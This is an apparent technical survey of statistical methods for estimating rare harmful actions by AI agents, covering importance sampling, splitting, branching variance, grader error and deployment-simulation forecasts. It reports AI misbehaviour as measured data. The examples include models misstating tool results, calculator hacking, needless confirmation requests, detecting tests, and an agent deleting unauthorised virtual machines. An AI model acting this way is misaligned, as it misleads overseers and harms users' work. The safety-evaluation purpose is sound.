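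One of Wu and Hilton's methods changes the probability of each input token separately, favouring tokens that raise the target token's score. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs with high scores. Both then weight the inputs by p(x)/q(x). The first method worked better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, which they attribute to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. Both methods beat two others that extrapolated from the model's internal activations or output scores without searching for examples.

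Importance sampling still has to find examples of the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a seemingly random code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Importance sampling also needs the exact probability of each input, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out. Wu and Hilton could calculate this because they drew every input token independently, but real users don't choose their words that way.

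Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept the prompt fixed and studied the model's random responses. They compared a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction produces a less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often. They limited the weights in two ways:

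- At each token, they could mix the unsafe model's probabilities with the original's. If the original has a share α in the mixture, no factor in the weight can exceed 1/α.
- They could switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Every later factor is then exactly 1.

Angell and colleagues tested the method on five models and 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request, always choosing the most likely token, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. With 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests. Estimates from 1,000 weighted responses per request generally agreed with estimates from those 10,000. Across the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than unweighted sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

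The smallest estimates are harder to trust. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was five in a trillion, but it rose to 1.5 in 1,000 for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. Ten thousand plain samples are too few to confirm a rate of five in a trillion. The estimate could also be that low because the unsafe model missed the ways the original model usually gives a harmful answer.

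*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* checked its estimates at much lower probabilities. It trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving away from the original's token probabilities. The penalty becomes stronger when the effective sample size falls too low. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a response of up to 50 tokens, because the original model's token probabilities give precise reference rates for such events.

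For ten events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the trained copy of GPT-2 Small needed about 1,100 responses of 50 tokens for 95% of the estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Including training, importance sampling used about 950 times less computation. For common events, training takes more computation than it saves. When the event was a sequence of three common words with a probability of 0.26%, importance sampling used about 60 times more computation than plain sampling.

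Savings were smaller for events that can happen in several ways. When three words had to appear in a fixed order, the largest savings were a factor of 2,090 in responses and 35 in computation, but these fell to 196 and 11 when any order counted. An agent can usually reach a harmful outcome in many more than six ways, the number of orders of three words, so the savings there may be smaller still.

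*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a score to direct sampling towards unusual responses. The method repeatedly changes part of a response, then keeps or rejects the new version. In a comparison in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, it worked well for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, even with a computing budget 38% larger than the trained model's.

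None of these papers estimates how often a tool-using agent causes a rare event in complete runs. Angell and colleagues leave conversations of several turns to future work. In those conversations, the weight would be the product of the weights for each of the model's turns. An agent may write tens of thousands of tokens, so even small changes to its behaviour would make such weights useless. A tester could instead change the agent for only a short part of the run. In the photo task, the changed agent could write the first command after the warning and the original agent could do the rest. Only the tokens of that command and the reasoning before it would then affect the weight.

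### Between splitting and importance sampling

Splitting and importance sampling both put more effort where the event is likely, but splitting needs only a count of copies to weight the runs. If a tester makes ten copies of a state, each counts as a tenth of a run. Splitting doesn't need token probabilities, so it works even with a model available only through a provider's interface. But it can only copy states that the original agent has reached. If an important state occurs once in 10,000 runs, a tester who starts 300 will probably have nothing to copy, whereas a changed agent might reach it often.

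*Sequential Monte Carlo* uses both weights and copies. It can run as follows:

1. The tester starts N runs with the changed agent, each with a weight of 1.
2. After a fixed number of actions, the tester pauses the runs and multiplies each weight by the ratio p/q for the tokens written since the last pause.
3. The tester records the average weight and draws N runs from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. This step copies runs with large weights and drops many with small ones. All weights return to 1.
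4. The tester repeats steps 2 and 3 until the last stretch. After it, the tester averages the weights once more, counting runs without the event as zero, and multiplies this by all the recorded averages.

*Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) describes fixed-effort splitting as a form of sequential Monte Carlo. The agent is unchanged, and a run's weight is 1 if it reaches the next level and 0 if it does not, so the recorded average is the fraction of runs that reached the level.

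| Method | Agent that continues the runs | What determines the weight | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Original | Number of copies | No run reaches the important states |
| Importance sampling | Changed | Token probabilities over the whole run | A few runs carry almost all the weight |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Original or changed | Progress or token probabilities since the last pause | Most runs descend from a few prefixes |

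Regular resampling stops the tester from using computation on runs with very little weight, but it does not restore the variety lost when the weights are very uneven. If one of 100 runs has a weight of 1 and the others have weights of 0.001, about 91 of the 100 new runs will be copies of the heavy one. All 100 have equal weights again, but the copies share a prefix, so they are not independent samples. To resample agent runs, the tester would need the token probabilities and a way to copy the environment at every pause.

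In 2024 Zhao and colleagues adapted sequential Monte Carlo to language models. Their version, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, learns to estimate how promising each unfinished response is and uses the estimates to steer the next tokens. Liu and colleagues compared it with the method of Angell's group and with their own weighted ensemble on the toxic story with a reference rate of 1.24 per 100,000, using 14,336 samples for each estimate.

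| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation per 100,000 | Share of estimates equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Best weighted ensemble | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |

Both methods that changed the model's behaviour gave noisier estimates than plain sampling, which would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 with the same number of stories. However, they gave estimates of zero much less often. With Llama-3.1-8B and requests about illegal goods, twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful answers in any of five repetitions, although the reference rate was 0.25%. This method learns from examples of the event, which are scarce when the event is rare.

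When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story and regraded the old samples, the same two methods gave estimates about 60% too low. The researchers prove that this problem remains even if the model is changed perfectly. The ideal model for estimating one event produces only that event, so it never produces the milder stories that the wider definition adds.

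## Dividing the budget and stating the uncertainty

With the right weights, an estimate is correct on average, but a tester usually runs the experiment once and must judge how far off that result might be. Suppose the tester pauses ten runs after the fiftieth action and samples 100 branches from each, and 200 of the 1,000 branches end in the event. If these were 1,000 independent runs, the estimate of 20% would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. But the branches come from only ten runs, so the standard error for the overall rate could easily be seven percentage points.

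### Branches that share a prefix

The 100 branches from one state all start with the same files, the same plan and the same earlier mistakes. If the agent has already decided not to check for duplicate names, every branch inherits that decision. Running more branches gives a more precise estimate of the conditional rate at this state, but no information about the states that other runs reach.

For n states with m branches each, the variance of the estimate has two parts:

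variance = B/n + W/(nm)

B is the variance of the conditional rate h between states. W is the average of h(1 − h) and measures the randomness of a single branch. Extra branches reduce only W's contribution to the variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance in the same way for models that answer each benchmark question several times. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which restores saved states of agent runs and samples continuations from them, gives a variance inversely proportional to the number of branches. That formula is for a fixed state, so it leaves out B.

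The share of the variance that lies between states is also the correlation between two branches from the same state:

r = B/(B + W)

It is zero if all states are equally dangerous, and one if each state either always or never leads to the event. Compared with the same number of independent runs, branching multiplies the variance by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of branches divided by the design effect, a definition that NCHS, the US health statistics agency, uses for its surveys. With r = 0.3 and 100 branches per state, the design effect is 30.7, so the 1,000 branches estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 33 independent runs would. Ten branches per state, or 100 in total, would match about 27 independent runs.

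For those ten states alone, the 1,000 branches give an average rate with a standard error of only 1.1 percentage points, because B no longer contributes to the error. An investigator studying ten moments of one incident needs this figure, while a developer deciding on a release needs the larger standard error. *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions.

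Pooling all the answers gives the wrong interval both for new problems and for the problems tested. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. The pooled interval was typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

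### Why r differs between experiments

The value of r can vary widely for the same average rate. In the photo task, suppose that half of the warnings lead to an overwritten picture in 1% of branches and the other half in 3%. Then B is 0.0001, B + W is 0.02 × 0.98, and r is 0.005. If instead one warning in 20 leads to an overwritten picture in 40% of branches and the others never do, the average is still 2%, but r is 0.39. With 20 branches per state, the design effect is 1.1 in the first case and 8.4 in the second.

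Published correlations between repeated attempts at the same task are mostly high. Zhou and colleagues found 0.59 to 0.95 on programming problems. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires finding facts in several documents. These studies measured success across different tasks, and the correlations may differ for rare harm across states of one task.

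Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless recommend a confidence interval that treats all attempts as independent. Their lowest correlation, 0.304, came from 26 hard questions with 64 attempts each. That gives a design effect of about 20, so the 1,664 attempts are equivalent to about 83 independent ones, and the recommended interval would be about 4.5 times too narrow for new questions.

### How many branches to take from each state

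Let c₁ be the cost of reaching a state and c₂ the cost of one branch. A fixed budget pays for a number of states proportional to 1/(c₁ + mc₂), so the variance is proportional to

(c₁ + mc₂)(B + W/m)

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on m. One, mc₂B, grows with m, and the other, c₁W/m, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best m = √(c₁/c₂ × (1 − r)/r)

In *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, Pettersson and Sisouphanthong use this formula to decide how many households to interview per village in Laos. They take the formula from a 1965 book by the statistician Leslie Kish. The village corresponds to the state, and the journey to the village corresponds to the prefix.

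In the photo task, 5% of runs get a warning, so the tester needs about 20 runs to reach one. If a branch costs about as much as a run, c₁/c₂ is 20, and with r = 0.3 the best number of branches per warning is √(20 × 0.7/0.3), or about 7. The table compares this with other choices for a budget equal to the cost of 2,700 branches.

| Branches per state | States | Total branches | Equivalent independent runs |
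|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 3 | 117 | 351 | 219 |
| 7 | 100 | 700 | 250 |
| 20 | 67 | 1,340 | 200 |
| 100 | 22 | 2,200 | 72 |

Anything from three to 20 branches works fairly well. The Lao survey interviewed 15 households per village when eight or nine would have been best, but this reduced its efficiency by only 2% to 6% at a typical correlation of 0.05. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong call the formula a crude guide because the costs and the correlation are uncertain and the best number of households differs for each quantity a survey measures. Likewise, for a tester who counts both deleted files and false reports, the best number of branches differs between the two.

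When obtaining states uses almost none of the budget, as with a large archive of saved runs, the best plan is to run one branch from each of as many states as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, if B is five times W, 100 questions with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 attempts each. Running more branches per state helps only when there are no more states to use. Even unlimited branches reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1/r compared with one branch per state. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, this factor was typically 1.34, which would narrow the interval by 14%.

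### Estimating r from a pilot

A pilot needs at least two branches per state, because with only one the tester cannot distinguish differences between states from chance. Suppose the tester samples two branches from each of 50 states. The event occurs in both branches at five states, in one branch at 12, and in neither at the other 33.

1. For each state, the tester multiplies the share of branches with the event by the share without it. The average over the 50 states, multiplied by m/(m − 1), estimates W. Here it is 0.12.
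2. The variance of the 50 shares is 0.114. Part of this is noise from having only two branches, so the tester subtracts W/m, or 0.06, to estimate B as 0.054.
3. The estimate of r is 0.054/(0.054 + 0.12), or 0.31.

This estimate is rough. Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the correlation on the other half, with an average error of about 0.1. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 attempts per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, but they wanted to report the correlation itself. A rough value is enough to choose m. With a cost ratio of 20, the best number of branches is nine if r is 0.2 and between five and six if r is 0.4.

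A small pilot gives little information about a rare event, since at a rate of 2%, 100 branches contain two events on average. The tester can instead pick a number of branches per state that works tolerably for a range of correlations. In the two versions of the photo task, the best numbers are 62 and 6, but using 20 would raise the variance by only about 30% above its minimum in either version.

### Intervals that count states

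The simplest interval uses one number per state, the share of its branches that end in the event. The standard error is the standard deviation of these shares divided by √n. For the pilot, it is 4.8 percentage points, so the estimate of 22% has a 95% interval from about 13% to 31%. The shares already include the noise from the branches within each state, so the tester doesn't have to add it.

Bootstrapping also works when the states have different weights or numbers of branches. The tester draws 50 states at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates the estimate using each drawn state's weight and all its branches. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. Drawing individual branches instead would treat branches from the same state as independent and make the interval too narrow. If some runs end before the branch point, the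 tester should draw from all the starting runs, so that the interval includes the uncertainty about how often runs reach that point.

All these methods need a reasonable number of states. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a recommended minimum of about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time give one 8% to 12% of the time. Bootstrapping also cannot draw a dangerous state that is missing from the original sample.

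To compare two agents, the tester should branch both from the same states, subtract one agent's share from the other's at each state, and calculate the standard error from those differences. Miller recommends the same kind of pairing for benchmark questions. If the two agents' shares have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

### When no branch contains the event

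If none of the 1,000 branches from ten states contains the event, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the average rate at those ten states. The bound does not apply to the overall rate, because the sample may miss states where the event is likely. Suppose one state in 20 has a conditional rate of 40% and the others have a rate of zero. Ten random states then have a 60% chance of including none of the high-rate states. In that case, a tester who applied the bound to the overall rate would report at most 0.3% when the true rate is 2%.

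The tester can get a safe bound by counting each state once. One branch from each state is an independent draw, so the probability of seeing no event at n states is at most (1 − p)^n, however many branches the tester takes. This gives an upper bound of 26% for ten states, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 states. Getting a smaller bound from the same number of states requires an assumption about r, which the tester cannot estimate without seeing any events.

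Drug regulators require the 3/n rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the drug may still cause the side effect, and that the 3/n bound can make an unobserved effect look more common than it is. A report should therefore write a bound of 1% as "at most 1%", because "1%" alone would read as an estimate.

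### Runs with a common ancestor

In multilevel splitting, several runs that end in the event may descend from the same starting run through repeated rounds of copying. If 30 of 35 logins to the live database descend from one refused login, the tester has learned mostly about that refusal. Cérou and Guyader proved a central limit theorem for adaptive splitting, but its variance depends on conditional rates that the tester doesn't know.

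*Variance estimation in the particle filter* (Lee and Whiteley, 2015) estimates the variance from a single experiment. Each starting run gets a label that its copies inherit. If a few labels account for most of the final runs, the estimated variance is large. The proofs assume that every run has a positive weight, but splitting gives zero weight to runs that miss a level. The tester most needs a warning when only a few labels survive, but the method also becomes unreliable then, as *Adaptive online variance estimation in particle filters* (2022) points out.

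The independent repetitions that Bréhier and Lelièvre recommend are safer. With ten repetitions, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by √10. This calculation requires no theory about ancestry, but all ten repetitions can still miss the same rare kind of state.

### Correcting for grader error

The intervals so far assume that the grader classifies every branch correctly. Let θ be the true rate, let the *sensitivity* q₁ be the share of real events that the grader catches, and let the *specificity* q₀ be the share of harmless branches that it passes. The expected share of flagged branches is

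θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose the grader catches 90% of events and passes 99% of harmless branches. At a true rate of 1%, it flags 1.89% of branches, and more than half of the flags are false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve the equation for θ, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (flagged share + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

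Here this gives (0.0189 − 0.01)/0.89, or 1%. The tester has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from branches that people have also classified, which adds uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the grader marks 30% of responses as correct, about 200 human-checked responses are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide. That is far too wide for a rare event. If people check 200 harmless branches, uncertainty in the specificity alone gives the 1% estimate a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way. Checking 5,000 reduces the margin to about 0.3 points.

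When the event is rare, it may be better for people to read every flagged branch and a random sample of the others. In 10,000 branches, the grader in the example would flag about 189, of which 90 are real. If people find no events in 500 of the unflagged branches, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.6% for the share of unflagged branches that contain missed events. The tester can then report a rate of 0.9% from confirmed events and an upper limit of about 1.5% that allows for missed ones. These figures don't yet include the uncertainty from the choice of states. The checked branches should come from many states, because something in a shared prefix may mislead the grader in every branch that contains it.

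A grader's error rates may also differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's quality by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is zero for a grader that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. When Fiedler used a single correction for both models, the comparison favoured the worse one with high confidence. Agents could cause a similar problem. Anthropic found that its monitors of models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A human-checked sample from another model would not have revealed this weakness.

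Anthropic's investigators read flagged outputs but could not check every classification by hand, and they trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. If the classification error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured difference is J times the true one, so it is too small but has the right sign. An edit that changes how the agent describes its actions could make the error rates differ. To account for the uncertainty, Fiedler recommends resampling the test data and the human-checked data separately. When the test data are branches, whole states should be resampled.

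### What a report should state

A low rate of harm can also come from agents that never reach the relevant decision. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) divides responses into harmful actions, refusals and neither. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to discover a conflict by searching a simulated mailbox, low rates of harm came mostly from runs that ended in neither harm nor refusal. If 10% of branches are harmful, it matters whether the agent refused in the other 90% or ran out of steps.

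A reader can judge a branching experiment if the report gives:

- the definition of the event, and whether the result is a conditional rate, an overall rate or the effect of an edit;
- the rule for choosing states, whether it used anything that happened later in the run, and each state's selection probability;
- the model version and settings, how the tester restored the states, which tools were real, and what happened when the original model resumed from the unedited states;
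- the number of starting runs, states and branches, with the number of events at each state;
- the maximum length of a branch, and the shares that ended in harm, in refusal and in neither;
- the estimate of r, the method for the interval, and whether the interval covers only these states or all the states that runs reach;
- for splitting, the risk score, the levels and the result of every independent repetition, including zeros;
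- the grader's sensitivity and specificity, how many branches people checked, and which model produced them;
- for a count of zero, the upper bound and the number of states behind it.

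## Starting from recorded deployment to forecast a new model

The estimates so far describe the model that produced the saved states. Before a release, a developer needs rates for a model that has no users yet, but can branch from records of people using the previous model.

### Replaying old conversations

In December 2025, Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI proposed *production evaluations*, which use recent conversations with real users to anticipate a new model's misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced a fuller version called *deployment simulation*. The new model responds to a random sample of user messages from recent conversations. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, so that the developer can add them to the list. Graders then count each kind to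 forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same graders read real conversations with it, and the developer compares the rates with the forecasts.

Each recorded conversation supplies one state and one branch. The branch is a single response, so nobody has to simulate the user. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not improve the forecasts much.

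The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All are the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last response in each conversation for 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

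### Realistic states and fewer signs of a test

A tester who invents scenarios has to imagine a failure before testing for it. Few testers would have thought of calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release from older conversations and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it before the release. This is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour, but it shows that a new fault can appear in branches even if the recorded model never had it.

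Recorded conversations also contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations with simulated ones and with a set of tests for scheming, which is when a model secretly works against its developers or users.

| Measure | Real conversations | Deployment simulation | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the transcript, classifies it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
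| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| The model's reasoning considers how someone will judge or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

Ordinary tests of ability were just as easy to recognise. The classifier relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it misclassified a real conversation, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

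In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment. The experiment therefore could not show whether a new model continuing another model's conversations would detect something odd about the earlier responses.

### How the GPT-5.4 forecasts turned out

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The table gives some of these final forecasts as cases per 100,000 responses.

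| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
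| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that false statements about tools would triple. It missed the rise in calculator hacking, mainly because the test environment did not match the real one. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts for GPT-5.4 and retrospective ones for earlier releases. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

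Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. The simulation was more accurate for six of the nine behaviours that both methods covered. The second assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but did no better overall on the scoring rule that the team had registered.

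The simulation did better on the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change forecast for eight of them. That comparison favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast must be wrong by at least that factor. Before a release, a developer also can't know which rates will change, only which forecasts differ from the old rate. In the published figures, the forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of 1.5 or more for eight behaviours. The real rate moved in the forecast direction for five of these. For the other three (calculator hacking, untrue facts and harassment), the simulation forecast a fall and the rate rose.

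Part of this error cancels if the developer simulates both models and compares the results. Williams and colleagues did this for nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with seven for the existing tests. The exception was disallowed sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell from 56 to 38 per 100,000 while the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

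The team also audited real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment missing from their list and found none. A behaviour that occurs in 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in 700,000, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit therefore rules out new behaviours at or above that rate, provided it detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times. The only test of that assumption so far is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking.

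### Coding agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI's employees use Codex, its coding agent, and the company has simulated this internal use for several models. To simulate the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, Williams and colleagues uniformly sampled about 120,000 runs for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.5 then carried out the last turn with simulated tool responses. In this test, it was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

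OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 compares a forecast of the model's misbehaviour with real use. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same recorded runs, and a monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. When employees started using the new model, the monitor recorded increases of a similar size.

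In one real case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code.

This is the best published evidence that the method works for agents, but the test was easier than forecasting from old logs alone. Some of the recorded runs came from a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so they already contained states that the new model tends to reach. The same kind of monitor produced both sets of rates, so anything it misses would be absent from both. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

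OpenAI based its forecast of about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 Codex tasks, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Later in September, the company published an addendum for GPT-6.1 Sol that includes another simulation of internal Codex traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues cite the addendum's 0.76% rate of *simulation awareness*, in which a model's reasoning treats its surroundings as simulated, in real internal use.

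The agents in that traffic were doing real work, so 0.76% is a false-alarm rate. A perfect simulator would produce the same rate, so a developer should compare simulated runs with that figure rather than with zero. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take harmful actions seriously even when the model has called its environment simulated.

### When the new model would reach different states

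The main bias in these forecasts comes from the recorded states themselves. The old model helped to create them, and the new model would have reached a different mix. Let p_old(x) and p_new(x) be the shares of runs in which each model reaches state x, and let h_new(x) be the new model's conditional rate there. The simulation estimates

forecast = Σ p_old(x) h_new(x)

but after the release, the rate will be

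actual rate = Σ p_new(x) h_new(x)

The two can differ a lot even if every conditional rate is right. In the photo task, suppose the old model usually adds the date to each file name before moving the file, so only 5% of its runs get a duplicate-name warning. After a warning, the new model overwrites the old picture half as often as the old model does. But it moves files under their original names, so 15% of its runs get a warning. Neither model overwrites anything without a warning.

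| | Runs with a warning | Overwriting after a warning | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, observed | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| New model, forecast from the old runs | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| New model, after release | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |

The forecast is that overwritten pictures will become half as common, but they become 50% more common. Simulating both models from the same recorded states doesn't correct the forecast, because it would accurately show that the new model handles warnings better but wouldn't measure how often the new model causes them. The forecast can also be too high. If the new model got a warning in only 1% of runs, the actual rate of overwritten pictures would be 0.01%, a fifth of the forecast.

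Importance weights could correct the forecast if the tester knew how often the new model gets a warning, which requires running the new model from the beginning. A thousand simulated runs would estimate the 15% share with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, even though they would include only one or two overwritten pictures. The tester could then multiply this share by the conditional rate measured from the old logs. This works only if the new model's warnings resemble those in the old logs. If the new model moves files in large batches, a single warning might concern 50 pictures, and the old logs may contain no such state to weight.

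Williams and colleagues measured the effect of the conversation mix in ChatGPT by having GPT-5.4 continue some conversations recorded with GPT-5.2 and others recorded with GPT-5.4. The model and the test software were the same in both cases, so any difference had to come from the conversations. For the worst forecasts, this difference was smaller than the error from the test environment. The two errors can partly cancel, so fixing the environment alone could make some forecasts worse.

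Conversations are a favourable case for this method because users write much of the prefix and the new model adds only one response. A coding agent, by contrast, creates most of its own state through hundreds of commands. In the Codex simulations, the new model carries out the whole last turn, so the old model's choices affect the simulation only through earlier turns. Cutting the runs earlier would further reduce the old model's influence, but the simulator would then have to generate more tool responses.

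Users change the mix too. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt during those weeks may partly explain this. If the variation comes from users, the developer should take conversations from the last few weeks instead of the whole life of the old model, as Williams and colleagues had done.

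The old model's responses can also affect h_new itself, since a model may imitate what it finds earlier in the text.

### New uses and very rare events

Old logs cannot contain some of the situations a new model may face, so sampling more of them would not help. For example, the new model may be able to use a tool that its predecessor lacked, or people may trust it with work they used to do themselves. Williams and colleagues caution that their results cover a series of fairly similar models and do not show that the method would work after a sudden jump in capabilities.

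A simulation can also miss very rare events because it includes too few conversations. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and weighting the results, but this still requires a conversation in which the failure can occur. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests for rare and severe harms.

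### Privacy and public conversations

A developer who replays conversations reuses text that people wrote for another purpose. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow it to improve its models with their data. It automatically removed identifying information beforehand and published only aggregate results. It left out temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts, and traffic from other companies' software that uses its models. For technical reasons, it also left out conversations with attached files. The ChatGPT forecasts apply mainly to the remaining traffic, and people who refuse to share their data may use the model differently.

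Outside researchers cannot see these logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to have their chats published without their names. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models write the last response in about 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

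Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the conversations were recorded before that model existed.

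Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the grader could no longer compare the uncertainty expressed in the reasoning with the model's answer.

WildChat is least useful for forecasting how agents behave. For six agent-related behaviours, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. An outside group that wants to forecast a coding agent's behaviour would need public records of long runs with tools, from people who have agreed to share them.

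## How the prefix influences the branches

Every branch inherits what the agent has already done and written, including any misconduct. Suppose the agent in the photo task has overwritten one old picture and noted in its plan that duplicates are safe to replace. When the next warning appears, it overwrites again in 60% of branches, compared with 2% at a first warning. The increase could come from the note, the earlier overwrite, or a general tendency to continue as before. The 60% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the agent starts overwriting pictures.

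### Continuing misconduct and beginning it

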